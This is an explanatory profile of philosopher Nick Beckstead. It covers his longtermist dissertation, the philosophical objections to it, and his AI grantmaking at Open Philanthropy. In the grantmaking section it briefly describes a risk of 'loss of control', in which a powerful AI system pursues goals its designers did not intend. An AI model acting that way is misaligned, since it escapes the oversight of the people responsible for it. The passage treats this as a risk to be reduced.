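# Nick Beckstead: his case for the far future, his AI grantmaking and his work on AI law

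## Who is Nick Beckstead, and why does he think the far future matters most?

Nick Beckstead is an American philosopher who wrote one of the first systematic defences of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. He studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and finished a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in 2013. He then became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 he joined Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, as a programme officer working on subjects including science and machine learning. He later ran the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. After working as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, he co-founded the Secure AI Project, which promotes laws on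 advanced AI, and he now heads it.

### The rough future-shaping argument

The defence of longtermism is his dissertation. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, holds that nothing is more important for the world as a whole than doing what is best for the general path our descendants follow "over the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years". He means best in expectation: take the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by its probability, and add up the results. His "rough future-shaping argument" has five steps:

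1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would be likely to shape the path of its descendants to a degree that is "not ridiculously small".
4. If the future is worth that much and we can shape it to that degree, then doing what is best for that path matters most.
5. So doing what is best for that path matters most.

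The bar in the third step is very low. An action that makes the future one millionth better, in expectation, clears it.

Beckstead qualifies the conclusion in several ways. He uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors to our species, and "important" and "better" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world. He sets aside whose duty it is to look after the future, how much the present generation must sacrifice for it, and how it weighs against justice or special obligations. The claim is about priorities for the world as a whole, and the best thing for a particular person to do may differ. He also doesn't think everyone should calculate their effects on the year one billion, just as a financial trader can do well without computing the expected return on every trade. He writes that he doesn't have "great confidence" in the thesis, but he thinks it could well be true and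 that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should.

### Speed and direction

To explain how people alive now could affect people a million years away, Beckstead starts with an ordinary good deed, curing a child's blindness. He calls the child's better life a proximate benefit, meaning one that is fairly quick and fairly predictable. But the child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, the parents may have more free time, and the school may spend less on special teaching. Each of those changes affects other people, who affect others in turn. These ripple effects may outweigh the benefit to the child if they go on for long enough.

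Many ripple effects only speed up development, so the world gets to the same places a little sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have, so he mostly just made it available sooner.

By contrast, a particular group of men wrote the US Constitution. They could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend. Beckstead calls a lasting shift of this kind a trajectory change. The world's development trajectory is his term for a rough summary of how things unfold over time. He pictures it as a stack of graphs with time along the bottom and wealth, technology, happiness or the state of culture up the side. A trajectory change alters the shape of these curves, whereas speeding up development moves the world along them faster. The extreme case is preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of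 humanity's potential.

Efforts to shape the future also differ in how narrowly they aim. Deflecting an asteroid is a targeted measure, meant to have one specific effect. Better education for talented young people is a broad measure, which relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee. Beckstead does not say which end of this spectrum holds the best opportunities, and he thought nobody knew. If the best measures are broad, following his philosophy may mean doing much of what well-meaning people already do, but if they are targeted, the usual way of judging good works could be badly wrong.

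### Counting in centuries

To value the future, Beckstead divides history into long periods, such as centuries, scores each on how well it goes, and adds up the scores. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he told Luke Muehlhauser that the boundaries between periods are arbitrary, but that this does little harm because the method is only an approximation. Four assumptions justify adding the scores.

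Period Independence is the assumption that lets Beckstead add up the value of different periods. It says that, by and large, how much a good century contributes to history does not depend on what happens in other centuries. He imagines world leaders who have decided that an asteroid defence is well worth building, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by an older civilisation, now out of reach, whose many members had splendid lives. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that the defence matters less because the universe has already had plenty of good in it. Some people will object that the overall shape of history matters, for instance whether things are getting better or worse. Beckstead allows such considerations within a period but not across periods, and adds that a longer future would probably do well on several of them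 anyway.

Additionality is the principle that a period in which people exist and live good lives is better than a blank one. Without it, an empty future might be no worse than a flourishing one. The strictest person-affecting views imply that it is no worse, because on those views people who exist only because of our choices do not count.

Temporal Impartiality is the principle that the value of a period doesn't depend on when it occurs, which rules out discounting distant centuries to almost nothing. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone buries broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the earlier injury would count as more than a hundred times worse than the same injury a century later.

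Under Risk Neutrality, a gamble is worth exactly its expected value. Beckstead needs this assumption because any single project will almost certainly do nothing for humanity's long-term prospects. It also creates his most serious theoretical problem, which he calls fanaticism, in which tiny chances of infinite value override everything else.

From these he estimates how long civilisation can be expected to last. He puts the chance that our descendants last a billion years, about as long as the Earth stays habitable, at 1 per cent or more, since a lower figure would require more knowledge of the future than anyone has. If they do, he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will also settle other star systems and survive until the last stars burn out, some 100 trillion years from now. One per cent of 1 per cent of 100 trillion years is 10 billion years, which is his minimum for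 the expected length of civilisation.

If ordinary good works made this century go twice as well worldwide as it otherwise would have, the gain would be worth one extra century. Now suppose humanity instead cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. A millionth of 10 billion years is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. Provided future centuries go at least as well as this one, the small cut in risk is worth at least a hundred times as much as the good works, leaving out their ripple effects. Beckstead thinks a cut of that size is well within reach. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth, governments have reduced their nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance, and all of these efforts could go further.

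Nearly all of that result depends on space settlement. Without it, but with the 1 per cent chance of a billion years on Earth, the expected future falls to about 10 million years. A one-in-a-million cut in risk then adds ten expected years, and doubling the value of the present century is ten times better. Risk would have to fall by one in 100,000 to match that. Beckstead grants that the space scenario sounds speculative, and he told Muehlhauser that he had not defended his claims about humanity's possible impact on the distant future as thoroughly as he could have, partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy". He added that duration isn't strictly necessary, because a very large number of successors, such as digital minds, would do as well. That may rescue the calculation, but it also relies on a speculative premise.

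The 1 per cent figure for a billion years also assumes more than it seems to. To have a 1 per cent chance of surviving those ten million centuries at a constant level of danger, humanity would need a risk of extinction of roughly one in two million per century. Beckstead cites estimates above 10 per cent for existential catastrophe in the coming century alone, so he needs at least a small chance that the danger falls enormously and stays low. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this kind of objection to longtermist arithmetic in general. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises him as holding that the expected number of future people is much lower than longtermists estimate. Beckstead does offer reasons why the risk might fall steeply. A civilisation spread over many planets could survive a disaster on any one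 of them, and better political institutions or surveillance technology might make war much rarer. Whether these reasons justify the 1 per cent figure is a matter of judgement, and no one has data on it.

Ordinary good works may also do better than the comparison suggests, because they speed up development, which could change the level of risk. Beckstead gives a rough calculation. Suppose the next hundred years carry a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. If faster progress got humanity through the same stretch in 99 years, and so cut the chance of war from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, extinction would become less likely by one in 100 million. Multiplied by 10 billion years, that is an expected gain of 100 years of civilisation from a single year's acceleration.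 He admits that somebody else could produce an equally rough calculation in which speeding up loses 100 years, and says only that he doubts the effects cancel out.

### Why not simply minimise existential risk?

Bostrom had drawn a narrower lesson from similar premises. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Beckstead agrees that reducing existential risk is perhaps the most attractive way to shape the far future. It works even for people who know very little about that future, and markets and governments have little incentive to do it.

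He does not think Maxipok follows, though. A lasting improvement in values or social norms might make the whole future a thousandth or a millionth better without drastically changing humanity's potential. By his numbers, a future that is one millionth better is worth the same 10,000 years as a one-in-a-million cut in risk. Preventing a catastrophe would do more good, but the small improvement may be much easier to bring about, and he sees no clear reason to expect risk reduction to be the better choice once ease is taken into account. He therefore proposes a more general rule, which is to produce positive trajectory changes and avoid negative ones.

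The argument's weakness is practical. Beckstead can list existential risks one by one, but he finds it unproductive to guess at specific smaller changes because their significance is rarely clear in advance. Nobody could have predicted what would follow from the life of Jesus, for example. He relies instead on indirect measures, such as improving education, science and political systems and spreading humanitarian values, which are hard to object to but also difficult to rank.

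Bostrom answered him the same year. The concept of existential risk is most useful, Bostrom wrote, if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and many good enough civilisations might in time drift towards the best track anyway. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published in January by the research organisation Forethought, takes up that reply and comes down on Beckstead's side. The paper splits the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the expected value of the future if none does. Write x for the action and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful. Then, counting a catastrophe as worth roughly zero:

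gain from x = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The left-hand product is the value of the action's effect on the odds of catastrophe. The right-hand product is the value of its effect on how good the future will be if catastrophe is avoided, and Maxipok leaves this out.

An imagined case shows the difference. Terrorists have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce this century's risk of extinction from such weapons from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the undamaged future is worth 100 and all other risks are ignored, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99. Forming it has an expected value of 95, because it gains one point from the better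 chance of survival but loses five from the lower quality of the future. Someone following Maxipok would still form it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Bostrom's two-clusters picture, which might still save the rule. First, surviving societies might converge on something close to the best form, but a secure dictator might learn what is right and not care. Second, value might have an upper limit that most surviving futures come close to, but suffering does not seem to have a matching limit, so bad futures would still vary enormously. Third, the very best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that anything else is worth next to nothing. The paper is agnostic about this third argument, but points out that groups with different values may divide the resources of space between them, in which case the future could be anywhere from almost worthless to superb,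 depending on how much each group holds.

A harder problem for Beckstead's side is whether small changes last. If the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time, a better constitution today will make no difference in a billion years. The 2026 paper adds two things the dissertation lacked: a mechanism by which changes could last, and specific decisions to target. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a set of laws or values indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. Settled star systems may also be easy to defend, so the first division of space could be permanent. People could then work directly on decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, claims to resources beyond the Earth, or the form of a world government. The paper rates such a lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.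 That estimate rests on judgement about technologies nobody has built, so the case against Maxipok as a strict rule looks much stronger than the case for any particular split of effort between survival and everything else.

### Factory farms, rich countries and poor ones

Early in the dissertation, Beckstead uses factory farming as one of two examples of how his argument might change ordinary priorities. He writes that reducing animals' suffering on farms would be extremely important by any standard that counts animals equally. But he believes it has very little ripple effect on the far future, so he had come to regard it as much less important, relative to other causes, than he used to. He gives no evidence for this belief. It is also in tension with his own remarks on trajectory changes, since a society that stopped factory farming might well have changed its values in a lasting way, and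 he lists spreading humanitarian values as a promising measure.

Beckstead's other example has drawn far more anger. He suggests that the ripple effects may be much smaller when we save a life in a poor country than when we save or improve one in a rich country, because rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers. He says the two are about equally important by ordinary enlightened humanitarian standards, provided the lives improve by comparable amounts. But it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

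The example illustrates what might follow if the best ways of shaping the future are broad, and Beckstead leaves open whether they are. He uses "important" in the restricted sense he gave it at the start, having good consequences for the world, so he is not ranking the worth of the people or what anyone owes them. He also sets aside cost by saying "other things being equal". When he returns to the example in his third chapter, he again says only that the ripple effects "may be" smaller in poor countries.

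The philosopher Émile P. Torres attacked the passage in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres presents it as a claim that we should "care more about people in rich countries than poor countries", objects that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism and exploitation, and argues that putting the lives of people in rich countries first would support white supremacy, in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of the term. This is part of a wider complaint, also made by Crary (2023), that longtermism draws attention away from present misery.

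Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the fullest defence, *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* (Balwit, 2021). She accuses Torres of selective quotation and stresses that Beckstead holds all lives to have the same intrinsic value. She adds that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries, and that he acted accordingly. Beckstead joined Giving What We Can, whose members give to effective charities, in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and he gave thousands of dollars to anti-poverty work as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year. Haydn Belfield had already answered an earlier version of the charge in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021). He argues that longtermists are not committed to giving to today's rich. They may fund scientists in wealthy countries, but they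 do so to benefit future generations.

The Current Affairs article prints the whole passage, including "other things being equal", so this defence's charge of selective quotation doesn't apply to the quotation itself. It does apply to Torres's gloss, which turns a claim about indirect effects into one about whom to care for. Balwit also suggests that philosophers' thought experiments are not practical advice. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* that this field aims to change what people do, and that some of its prescriptions have reached extremely powerful people. Torres seems right, and Beckstead himself put the example in a section on why his question matters in practice.

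The point about cost is stronger for anyone deciding where to give. If a charity can save fifty lives in a poor country for the price of one in a rich country, giving to the rich country would be better only if saving a life there had ripple effects more than fifty times larger. Beckstead doesn't estimate how much larger they are.

Beckstead may even be wrong that saving a life in a rich country does more good than saving one in a poor country. His only two reasons, innovation and productivity, suggest that it speeds up development more. But he ranks faster development below trajectory changes, and he concedes in the same dissertation that it might raise existential risk instead of lowering it. If it does, the larger ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country would count against saving it.

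## Does the argument survive its strongest objections?

Beckstead's case depends on adding up the value of good centuries. Critics can deny that people in future centuries count in full, that another good century always adds as much value as the last, or that anyone can influence the distant future much. They can also accept all three claims and still refuse to give so much weight to a small chance of an enormous future.

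### Making people happy, or making happy people

Many people feel that we have reason to improve people's lives but no reason to create more happy people. Defenders of person-affecting views build on this thought by separating people whose interests count fully from "extra" people, who count for less or not at all. Some treat everyone who doesn't exist yet as extra, while others treat people as extra if their existence depends on the choice at hand. On either definition, nearly everyone in the far future is extra, so it matters little if they never exist.

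In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, Wiblin (2017) asked Beckstead why he rejects these views. Beckstead illustrated the intuition behind them with a show of hands. If a splendid future civilisation never comes about and we ask everyone harmed by this to raise a hand, nobody does, because the people who would have lived in it don't exist. He replied with the reverse case. If we prevent a future in which huge numbers of people would have had terrible lives, nobody can raise a hand to say they benefited either, yet few people would call that achievement worthless.

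The formal argument for person-affecting views has the same problem. Its premises are that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. They imply that creating a happy child doesn't make the world better. But they also imply that conceiving a child whose short life will be nothing but pain doesn't make the world worse, and Beckstead rejects the argument for that reason.

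A defender can respond that the value of extra lives is asymmetric: bad lives count against an outcome, but good lives don't count in its favour. Beckstead then imagines a mother choosing between two prospects for a future child. The first gives a 99.99 per cent chance of a rich and flourishing life and a 0.01 per cent chance of a life not worth living. The second gives a neutral life for certain. On the asymmetric view, only the possible bad life counts, so she should choose the second prospect.

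The same reasoning applies to saving the whole world. If we set aside everyone alive today, saving it doesn't seem worth the risk, because a superb future would count for nothing, while a future that went badly for even a few people would count against saving it.

One possible reply is to judge the child's prospects as a whole, so that creating someone with a very good chance of a good life counts as neutral. Beckstead changes the example so that a different child would exist in each outcome. The mother can then no longer appeal to any one child's good prospects, but the first option still seems much better.

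This is a strong argument against the strict asymmetric view, but it proves less than it seems to. Someone with a person-affecting view can still oppose extinction for the sake of people alive today. The asymmetric view also counts future misery in full, so someone who holds it could think the far future matters enormously because so much suffering might happen there.

Moderate versions give extra people a fraction of the normal weight, such as 5 per cent. These handle extinction better, but they still give wrong answers if bad lives keep their full weight. Take a 95 per cent chance of a life worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of one worth −100. The gamble scores 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so a guaranteed neutral life, which scores 0, again ranks higher.

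Beckstead adds that even a weight of 1 per cent would leave the far future very important. That is true of his headline figure of 10 billion expected years, 1 per cent of which is 100 million. Without space settlement, the expected future is about 10 million years, and 1 per cent of that is 100,000. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would then be worth about five weeks.

Beckstead's own view also faces a difficult case. Suppose a philanthropist can either pay for surgery to restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. If extra people count in full, paying for the births looks better, because the children would get sight along with everything else in a good life. Beckstead concedes that this conclusion is hard to believe and hard for him to avoid, but he finds it easier to accept than what the opposing view implies.

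He also concedes that he hasn't covered every person-affecting view. He leaves out the view of the philosopher Christopher Meacham, who matches people in one possible outcome with counterparts in another, so that an outcome can be worse for someone even if different individuals would exist in each. Beckstead told Wiblin that Meacham's was "a bit of an underrated paper". He said that he had thought less about it and had certain objections, but he didn't say what they were. His case against person-affecting views is therefore missing a reply to Meacham, which is the reply a defender of those views would most want.

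### Can history have enough good in it already?

Larry Temkin, who supervised the dissertation, developed what Beckstead calls a capped model of value. Temkin compares it to gymnastics, where judges score each event out of ten and add up the scores, so a gymnast who falls off the bars can't make up for it with an extraordinary performance on the beam. Each thing that matters might likewise contribute only a limited amount of value. If flourishing over time has such a limit, and humanity comes close to it after 100 million years, then later centuries add almost nothing. If the limit lies hundreds of trillions of years away, Beckstead's argument hardly changes. Temkin himself rejects using the model to limit the value of future generations.

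Two examples make the limit appealing. In the Last Colony, civilisation has lasted a billion years on an Earth that is about to become uninhabitable, and it can survive another billion by moving to one new planet. In the Very Last Colony, civilisation has lasted 100 trillion years, the last stars are burning out, and it can survive a final billion years by moving to the one place left. Moving seems far more important in the first case than in the second.

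Beckstead suspects a known bias toward judging a benefit by its proportion to the whole rather than its absolute size. In one experiment, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Similarly, the Last Colony and the Very Last Colony each add a billion good years, but the first doubles the length of history while the second extends it by one part in 100,000.

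He then changes the second example so that, after 100 trillion years, our descendants discover that they were wrong about physics and can flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If they have already reached the limit, it hardly matters whether they flourish for that extra time, which is very difficult to believe. If a defender raises the limit to avoid this result, the limit becomes irrelevant to any decision people will ever face. The capped model also implies that settling the last planet would be a mistake, because success there could add nothing and a plague could still make things worse.

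In a less extreme model, each extra century adds less value than the one before, but the total has no upper limit, just as square roots keep growing ever more slowly. This model avoids the worst of those results and weakens Beckstead's argument less. If the value of a good century eventually settled at 10 per cent of its original level, the far future would still be worth vastly more than the present.

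Simply adding up good periods has its own well-known problem. Doubling the length of an excellent history while making every century very slightly worse seems like an improvement. But repeating this step often enough produces an immensely long history in which every century is barely worth having. If each step was an improvement, this history must be better than the original. This is a version of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a big enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

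The capped model stops the chain because doubling eventually adds nothing. Beckstead says that his side can stop it too, by holding either that a mediocre century makes history worse or that one of the small steps crosses a line of huge moral importance. His side could also accept the conclusion. He recommends spreading one's confidence across these options rather than picking one. That is a fair account of an unsolved problem, but his calculations depend on which option is right. If mediocre centuries make history worse, a future full of them is a loss, and he cannot treat a longer future as better without knowing how good it will be.

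### Distance and prediction

Beckstead told Wiblin that he hears the case for discounting the future from people influenced by economics, and never really from philosophers. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, even an endless future would be worth only about 100 years at today's level. Beckstead thinks discount rates work well for comparing similar goods over a few decades, since money invested now can grow. But he says the approach "goes a little bit crazy" when it values a billion years of utopia, a billion years from now, at less than a penny. This seems right as a reply to anyone who would value wellbeing less simply because it comes later.

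Other people object that nobody can predict the distant future well enough to improve it. Beckstead replies that they would have to believe nothing useful can be done about nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics or advanced AI. Thousands of people working on pandemic preparedness could plausibly help the world detect an outbreak sooner or develop a vaccine faster, even though one person may feel powerless.

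The reply works for extinction because preventing it takes only a few decades of foresight, while its effects last forever. The reply is much weaker for attempts to improve the far future through better values or constitutions, whose effects might fade. Beckstead granted that somebody might reasonably prefer to improve the institutions of powerful countries, whatever they think about the long run. He said the disagreement would then be about how large the global risks are and how much people can reduce them.

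David Thorstad grants that people can reduce the risk of extinction, and asks how much the reduction is worth. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. A civilisation that survives the present century can then expect a total value of v/r, counting that century. Now suppose that people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The probability of survival rises by f × r, so

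gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value, however high that risk is, because every later century would be as dangerous as before. A constant risk reduces the expected value of later centuries in the same way as a discount rate, so Beckstead can't avoid this problem by rejecting discounting.

In Thorstad's simple model, where extinction risk stays at 10 per cent a century, a one-in-a-million reduction in that risk adds about nine hours to humanity's expected survival. Beckstead's figure for the same reduction is 10,000 years, because he gives a 1-in-10,000 chance that the risk falls to almost nothing and humanity lasts 100 trillion years. Thorstad's model doesn't refute him, since it assumes the risk never falls, but it shows that nearly all of the astronomical value lies in one improbable future. The last part of Beckstead's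 dissertation is about whether improbable futures should have that much influence.

### The devil's tickets

God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. The devil keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
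|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |

(The dissertation gives 99.99 per cent as the chance kept in each trade, but its final figure fits 99.9.)

Every trade looks like an excellent deal, but a man who takes them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead calls a view reckless if it favours taking every trade, so that a tiny chance of a big enough prize beats any sure thing. A timid view favours stopping at some point where no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The only other option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

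Beckstead's own assumptions are reckless, because if good centuries add up without limit and a gamble is worth its expected value, a large enough prize can justify a gamble at any odds. The capped model avoids this but is timid.

Timidity has a serious drawback. Suppose extra years of life add little value beyond about 10 billion, and a timid person must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person has to turn down the second toss, because they value the additional years less than avoiding one more second of misery.

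A limit on how bad things can get leads to worse results. Suppose ten trillion people suffering for a year is already close to that limit. The timid person would then accept a coin toss where one side makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead and the other gives somebody two enjoyable days rather than one.

Recklessness leads to fanaticism, in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome beats any finite one. Beckstead proves this in a few steps:

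1. Take any finite reward, such as a million happy years for certain, and any chance, however small.
2. By recklessness, some larger finite number of years, at that small chance, is better than the million.
3. Living forever is better than living for that larger number of years, so the same small chance of living forever is better too.
4. By transitivity, the small chance of living forever is better than a million years for certain.

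He imagines distant descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for infinite value anyway. If they are fanatics, they will keep looking however often they fail, as long as any doubt remains.

Fanaticism might not change much about what we should do today. If infinite value is possible, our descendants will be far better placed to find it, so fanatics may simply want humanity to survive and flourish. Beckstead compares fanatics to someone in 1500 who has read about telephones in a novel and wants people to use them well one day. That person would do better to teach or defend science than to draw telephones.

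He has no solution to the paradox, and recommends using inconsistent principles "tastefully". For finite outcomes, he would keep adding up good periods and going by expected value. He would assume that whatever is best for the far future is also best for reaching infinite value. If that assumption were wrong, he would become timid. He points out that physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade despite knowing it was inconsistent, because they had nothing better.

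The comparison with Bohr's model makes his method look better supported than it is. Physicists could run experiments to find out where the model worked, but Beckstead himself says that moral theories have few external checks. His rule also drops expected value only when the values become infinite, which leaves it in place for the large finite values that support his thesis. A critic who finds a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 trillion years too speculative could stop using expected value earlier, and taste alone wouldn't show that the critic was wrong.

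### The paper with Teruji Thomas

Beckstead later returned to the problem with the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas. Their paper *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows that the choice between timidity, recklessness and giving up transitivity doesn't depend on expected value theory. Thomas has said that the main ideas are Beckstead's.

One new argument makes timidity look worse. It starts with a rescue that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change turns this into a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 999, which is plainly better. The second raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final rescue is better than the first, although it is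 slightly less likely to save anyone. In some such case, a timid person has to deny that the final rescue is better, and so has to reject one of the changes.

The reckless also face a new problem. Beckstead and Thomas build a gamble with a half chance of one prize, a quarter chance of a second, an eighth chance of a third, and so on. They make each prize so large that the chance of winning it is better than having the previous prize for certain. The gamble is then better than every one of its possible outcomes, so the player should want to give back whatever they win and play again, which seems absurd.

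An obvious reply is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But if someone describes outcomes in enough detail, every one of them is improbable, and the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst results of a gamble. The repaired rule still gives strange answers near the threshold. Under it, a gamble that would create 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than one that would create a single good life with a probability just above it.

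Becoming convinced that timidity is correct may not help either. Suppose people handle uncertainty between moral theories by maximizing expected utility, and always prefer an option that is better on one theory and worse on none. Their overall scale of value is then a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so anyone who gives recklessness any credence has to be reckless. Beckstead and his co-author suggest that this may count against handling moral uncertainty this way, but they leave the paradox unsolved.

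Other philosophers have asked how much of this threatens longtermism. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that rules out mainstream longtermist projects without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to keep putting extinction prevention first if the chance of success were only one in a quadrillion. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, an online digest of a working paper by Petra Kosonen, presents her argument that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism.

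Beckstead's figures suggest that his argument is weaker if we ignore very small probabilities. With his one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, the chance that the cut prevents extinction and humanity then lasts a billion years on Earth is about one in 100 million. For a future among the stars, the chance is one in ten billion. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion would count the first outcome, worth about ten expected years, but not the second, worth about 10,000. Preventing extinction would still be worth a good deal, but it would no longer far outweigh everything else.

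### A broader foundation

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rebuilt the case in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), trying to rely less on any one theory of value. They argue only that in the most important decisions people face now, such as how to spend philanthropic money, the best options are those that are best for the far future. For readers who hold person-affecting views, they point to choices that would affect future people who will exist anyway, such as choices that influence what kind of world government or advanced AI comes to dominate.

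Their most restricted estimate assumes no space travel and a humanity that lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years. At 10 billion lives a century, that makes 100 trillion future lives. If a billion dollars spent on AI safety cut existential risk by one in 100,000, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

This removes Beckstead's dependence on the last stars, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. To last a million years on average, humanity would need an extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century, far below the figures longtermists usually give for this century. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They don't think anyone can settle the question yet, but they suspect that the chances involved, at least for society as a whole, are not small enough for fanaticism to matter.

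## Which AI risks did he fund work on, and how did he choose?

Beckstead was slow to act on his argument. While writing his dissertation about the far future, he was also working on poverty through Giving What We Can. He later told Wiblin that devoting his life to a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good "felt a little bit crazy", especially because he hadn't thoroughly checked the claims about AI and space settlement. He also hoped that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, would reduce existential risk as it grew.

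By 2017, he was spending most of his time at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on grants for biology and the effective altruism community. He also investigated AI grants and thought a little about how to divide money between causes. By then, he had become less sceptical of targeted measures.

### Ranking the risks

Beckstead compared global catastrophic risks by their expected harm, how much money and talent already went into reducing them, and how much anyone could do about them. Open Philanthropy had scored the risks in a spreadsheet some years earlier, and he still mostly agreed with the result, which put advanced AI and pandemics first. He thought both were among the risks most likely to derail civilisation, and philanthropists gave them little attention. Open Philanthropy was the largest foundation funding work on either.

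Beckstead conceded that it is harder to tell whether work is useful for AI or pandemics than it is for malaria or asteroids. He thought preparation could still make progress, given some chance that AI would transform the world within a couple of decades. This answer is weak, since a large risk may get little money because nobody knows how to reduce it, and in that case extra money does little good.

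He saw two dangers from AI. One is loss of control, in which a very powerful system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The other is concentration of power, in which the system does what its users want, but their intentions are bad for the world and their lead in AI gives them power over everyone else.

These dangers could make each other worse. A powerful system might be hard to make safe, while each developer also fears what its rivals would do if they built one first. Beckstead called this combination "a recipe for harm" but didn't explain how the harm would come about. Most likely, developers would cut corners on safety to stay ahead, even if all of them would rather go slowly.

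Researchers could therefore make good technical progress and still leave a political problem. Beckstead wanted people to work out how to handle very powerful AI in a way that dealt with both dangers and that the main companies and governments could accept. Open Philanthropy was "really struggling" to find people for this work, known as AI strategy, because effective altruists had mostly discussed the technical side. He hoped more of them would take relevant jobs in the US government, though he said the field had no use for 2,000 strategists.

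### The grants he investigated

Open Philanthropy named Beckstead as an investigator (a staff member who examines a possible grant) for at least eight AI grants. Other people wrote the public explanations of these grants, and he reviewed them.

The fullest explanation of how he chose concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to work on misalignment. In 2016 it was looking for mathematical foundations for reliable AI. For example, its researchers wanted to know how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Few outsiders could judge such work, so Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight academics to review a handful of recent results. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, also spent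 about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda, and Beckstead questioned its staff about management and budgets.

After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy judged the results to be poor, comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff.

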